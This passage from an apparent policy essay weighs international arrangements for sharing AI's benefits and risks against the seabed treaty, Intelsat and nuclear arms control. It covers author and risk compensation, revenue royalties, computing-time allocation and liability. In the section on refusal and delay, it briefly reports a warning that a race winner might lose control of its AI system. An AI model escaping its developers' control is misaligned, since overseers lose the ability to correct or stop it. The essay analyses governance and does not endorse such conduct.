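These figures show that developers received something valuable for almost nothing, but not how much they owe, because the cost of rewriting a text is neither what its author lost nor what the developer gained from it. The argument also supports paying authors rather than humanity as a whole. If developers paid by the word, most of the money would probably go to richer countries, whose people have written much more of the web. A farmer who has never been online would get nothing. Most web pages also don't identify their authors in a form that a payment system could use.

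Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, avoids the problem of identifying authors by treating published knowledge as a shared resource. He compares AI companies to the English landowners who turned common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800. He argues that the companies hope for revenues in the trillions, while the people who built the commons have received little beyond a settlement of about $1.5 billion with authors whose books Anthropic used. However, enclosure stopped villagers from using the land, whereas Wikipedia remains available after a company trains on it. Williams accepts this difference but replies that AI still damages the commons by flooding it with poor material, which volunteers and reviewers then have to sort out.

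A related argument is for access instead of money. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points out that patents and copyrights expire, and that libraries lend to people who cannot pay. By analogy, a model trained on public knowledge should not serve only those who can afford it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Khong and Su Wai Mon, 2023) goes further and proposes freeing basic AI components from intellectual property protection. That would help a university in Ghana build its own tools, but it would raise no revenue, and it would be reckless for a model with dangerous abilities. An objection to all these claims is that people may normally profit from public knowledge without owing anything for it, as a novelist does who learned to write in a public library.

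Shared risk is a better basis for a claim by everyone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, she shares the danger without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she share the benefits too. They call the general rule the Risk Compensation Principle, and it applies regardless of who owns the model or wrote the training data.

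The principle of compensating people for risk could require far more than any existing proposal offers. If a project added a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for each of the world's 8.3 billion people, and each would accept $1,000 to bear it, the developer would owe $8.3 trillion. With a risk of one in 100,000 and a price of $10, it would owe $83 billion. MacAskill's draft treaty would pay each person about 30 cents from a year's profit, in addition to an equal payment to each country. Bostrom and colleagues add that charging for risks while ignoring their benefits to others may discourage useful experiments. Governments also disagree about the size of the danger, and some would rather prevent it than be paid for it. The argument therefore supports limits and a right to be heard at least as strongly as it supports a dividend.

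### What can governments divide?

Much of the 1982 seabed treaty dealt with how to divide sites, tonnes of nickel and places in the queue. A tonne of ore can go to only one buyer, but copying model weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so dividing a model among states would be pointless. The greater danger is that one leaked copy could supply the whole world. Hatz reports that even researchers who want to control chips as treaties control uranium find no direct nuclear parallel for this risk.

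But running a model takes scarce chips and electricity. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places AI resources on a range from knowledge, which many people can use at once, to computing power, which they must compete for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, or about eleven times its annual revenue at the October rate. A state with permission to use a model but no computing time would benefit very little.

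The seabed's reserved sites are a reasonable guide to dividing computing time, but a state that isn't ready to use its share should be able to sell the time or lend it to a neighbour. Ore can stay on the ocean floor for 15 years while a poor state looks for a partner, whereas an unused hour of computing is lost, and the chips soon become outdated.

### How does existing revenue change the bargain?

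Income from seabed mining has been expected for half a century but has not arrived. As recently as 2024, Mirasola described mining as on track to begin that year, and it did not. AI companies, by contrast, already have paying customers. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic reported about $17 billion.

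OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $55.6 billion over the first nine months of the year, by Asianet Newsable's figures. A 2 per cent royalty on that would have raised $1.1 billion, ten times what Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet expected three seabed mines to pay in a full year. A share of the companies' profits might have raised nothing. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on both companies' results, gives third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic.

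It also gives Anthropic an "adjusted" operating margin of 15 per cent, which would be a profit of about $2.5 billion. A 10 per cent profit share would therefore have paid either $254 million or nothing for the same quarter, depending on which measure of profit the agreement used. An agreement would also have to define revenue, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

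Indifference to distant income made the 1994 seabed concessions easier, but negotiators on AI cannot count on it. Bostrom and colleagues argued that risk-averse countries should agree to share AI's gains before anyone knows who will develop it, much as people buy insurance before a fire. By late 2026 investors and governments had a fairly good idea of who the early winners were, so those winners would have more reason to resist sharing. The argument still partly applies, because today's leaders could lose their position and a new body's own revenue could still only be forecast. The seabed treaty is still a good example of defining payments in detail before they fall due.

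### What would refusal and delay cost?

The United States lost no mining income by staying outside the seabed treaty, and other governments eventually improved their offer. Holding out seems to have worked there, but in AI its value depends heavily on which state tries it. A leading state with a growing advantage could expect better terms the following year, but a state with no developers could find that other states no longer needed it to sign.

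How much this matters depends on whether the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting lead. It might not, because spies could copy the leader's work and because, as Rendall and colleagues report, a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army. In that case, a state that refuses at first can join later at a moderate disadvantage, much as industrial states did at sea. But if the lead does last, a follower that refuses could be permanently disadvantaged.

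A leader's refusal could also harm the leader. Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner of a race might lose control of the system it had built. A government that believed this would have a motive to accept restraint, one that no seabed miner ever had. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Washington and Beijing do not yet have a comparable shared view of AI.

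Delay is a separate problem. The seabed treaty took effect 12 years after it was adopted. At that pace, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2039, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The industry is also growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August.

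A compute threshold would be obsolete after such a wait. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, after 12 years a developer could match a model trained at the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in MacAskill's draft with slightly less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2. Even if it fell only 1.5-fold a year, the developer would need less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Treaties don't have to be this slow, as Intelsat's two-year negotiation showed. A shock can also speed them up. According to the research on the early atomic age that Hatz reviews, governments seriously considered plans between 1944 and 1951 that they would normally have dismissed as naive. But none of those plans for international control succeeded, so a crisis may lead governments to consider radical terms without adopting them.

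### Who pays for harm outside the body?

Too much nickel lowers the price, which hurts exporters but helps buyers. The 1982 treaty could plausibly leave the exporters' losses to a compensation fund. An unsafe AI system, by contrast, could injure people in states that never joined the body, with no matching gain for anyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that compensating the victims afterwards may be impossible, because they are dead or the party responsible cannot afford to pay.

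The nickel ceiling is a poor guide here, but seabed mining itself is a better one. Dozens of countries want to hold it back because the damage to marine life could be irreversible and would spread beyond the mining site. Nuclear power offers a more developed model. Hatz describes research on laws that make a plant's operator liable for an accident, cap that liability, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Governments could write similar rules for an AI body and extend them to victims in non-member states. Insurance would work better for an attack on a hospital network than for a global catastrophe, for which no fund would be large enough. For the worst outcomes, outsiders would need some say in whether to take the risk.

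### Does the Intelsat model still hold?

In Forethought's study of Intelsat, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar list four differences between satellites and AI. They conclude that none of the differences undermines Intelsat as a model and that some make it more suitable. They do not argue that governments should build AGI together or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

**Size of benefits.** They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion. They argue that allies will accept terms that favour the United States when even a small share is worth so much. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that a state that became rich enough could give everyone in the world a good life for 0.1 per cent of its GDP. These arguments are persuasive about money but less so about control, because a larger prize also gives the strongest member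 more to gain from taking everything, and a small share of a decisive military advantage may be worth nothing.

**Military use.** MacAskill and Hadshar concede that AI's greater military importance makes a joint project harder. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite programmes because of American arms-export rules. Armed forces could keep their most sensitive traffic on their own satellites, which left Intelsat mainly commercial. But one general AI model might both write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full access to a few close allies, but that would do nothing to reassure China. Military use is the most damaging of the four differences, because a body that kept out every rival would lose the main safety reason for founding it.

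**Government involvement.** The US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the American rockets. Private companies lead in AI and own almost all the specialised chips. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved, and think a joint project will be harder to run unless governments can quickly hire experts. The problem looks larger now than when they wrote in March 2025. Congress created COMSAT before there was a satellite business to take over, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are already worth about $3 trillion together. An international body could still hire them as contractors, as Intelsat hired Hughes, but Hughes did not compete with Intelsat by selling its own worldwide satellite service.

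**Dependence on allies.** The United States did not need foreign satellite technology in 1964, but in AI it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes an agreement more attractive to both sides, though perhaps slower to negotiate. They also note that the dependence could end once the United States has its own chip industry or enough chips. Allies can therefore reasonably expect better terms at the start, but the dependence gives them little reason to think those terms will last.

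Larger benefits and greater dependence on allies make it easier to reach an agreement, but the assessment that cites these factors mostly concerns whether governments could found such a body. Intelsat's members never had to restrain a partner that was becoming independent of them, so its history provides almost no evidence that an AI body would stay together after a breakthrough. The model is still useful for drafting because weighted votes, competitive contracts and a temporary first agreement can all work for a technology that companies build.

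### What can a handful of cases prove?

MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept". One success shows that such a body can work, but it is weak evidence of how often such bodies do. If an analyst starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, one success raises the expected rate from 50 to 67 per cent, but the true rate still has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 16 and 99 per cent. Counting the Enterprise, which never mined, as a failure brings the expected rate back to 50 per cent. This calculation is generous because it treats Intelsat as a random example, whereas researchers looking for a model are more likely to notice an organisation that launched satellites than one that collapsed during negotiations.

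Each case also had several possible causes, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons why Intelsat came together quickly: the United States was in a hurry, few parties negotiated, and a temporary agreement postponed the hardest questions. Since all three were present, nobody can tell whether two would have been enough. The 1994 seabed agreement presents the same problem. Industrial states joined after the terms changed, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed and, as Mirasola notes, free-market economics was in fashion, so a similar rewrite in 1984 might have failed.

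Many of the seabed terms were never applied. No company has paid the profit shares in the 1982 treaty, no arbitrator has set a price for a forced sale of mining equipment, and no official has turned down a mine because of the nickel formula. The history of these terms shows that several rich governments would not ratify them, but not whether the Enterprise would have mined efficiently or wasted its members' money. The treaty's failure to win those governments' support is therefore not proof that sharing technology doesn't work in practice.

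Hatz discusses the limits of such precedents in her review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun 1946 with a different Baruch Plan. Others warn about relying on a single case and about biases in the historical record. The record of Intelsat's later years has an obvious bias, since much of the account of its dispute with ITSO comes from ITSO.

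Hatz nevertheless defends such comparisons. She argues that they provide concepts for describing rivalry, help policymakers avoid repeating failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI does not resemble a bomb. An important difference between the two can also show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her defence is fair, but her selection of works may make the method look more useful than it is. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which leaves out anyone who considered the comparison and concluded that it offered no useful recommendations.

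Some conclusions do not depend on history. MacAskill's draft could give the United States two-thirds of the votes, which follows from arithmetic and not from Intelsat's record. Claims about how governments will behave are much weaker and may soon lose their relevance. Hatz notes that as AI has advanced, researchers have already shifted from comparing it to the discovery of fission to comparing it to later arms-control treaties, and that the most useful comparison might change faster than they can study it.
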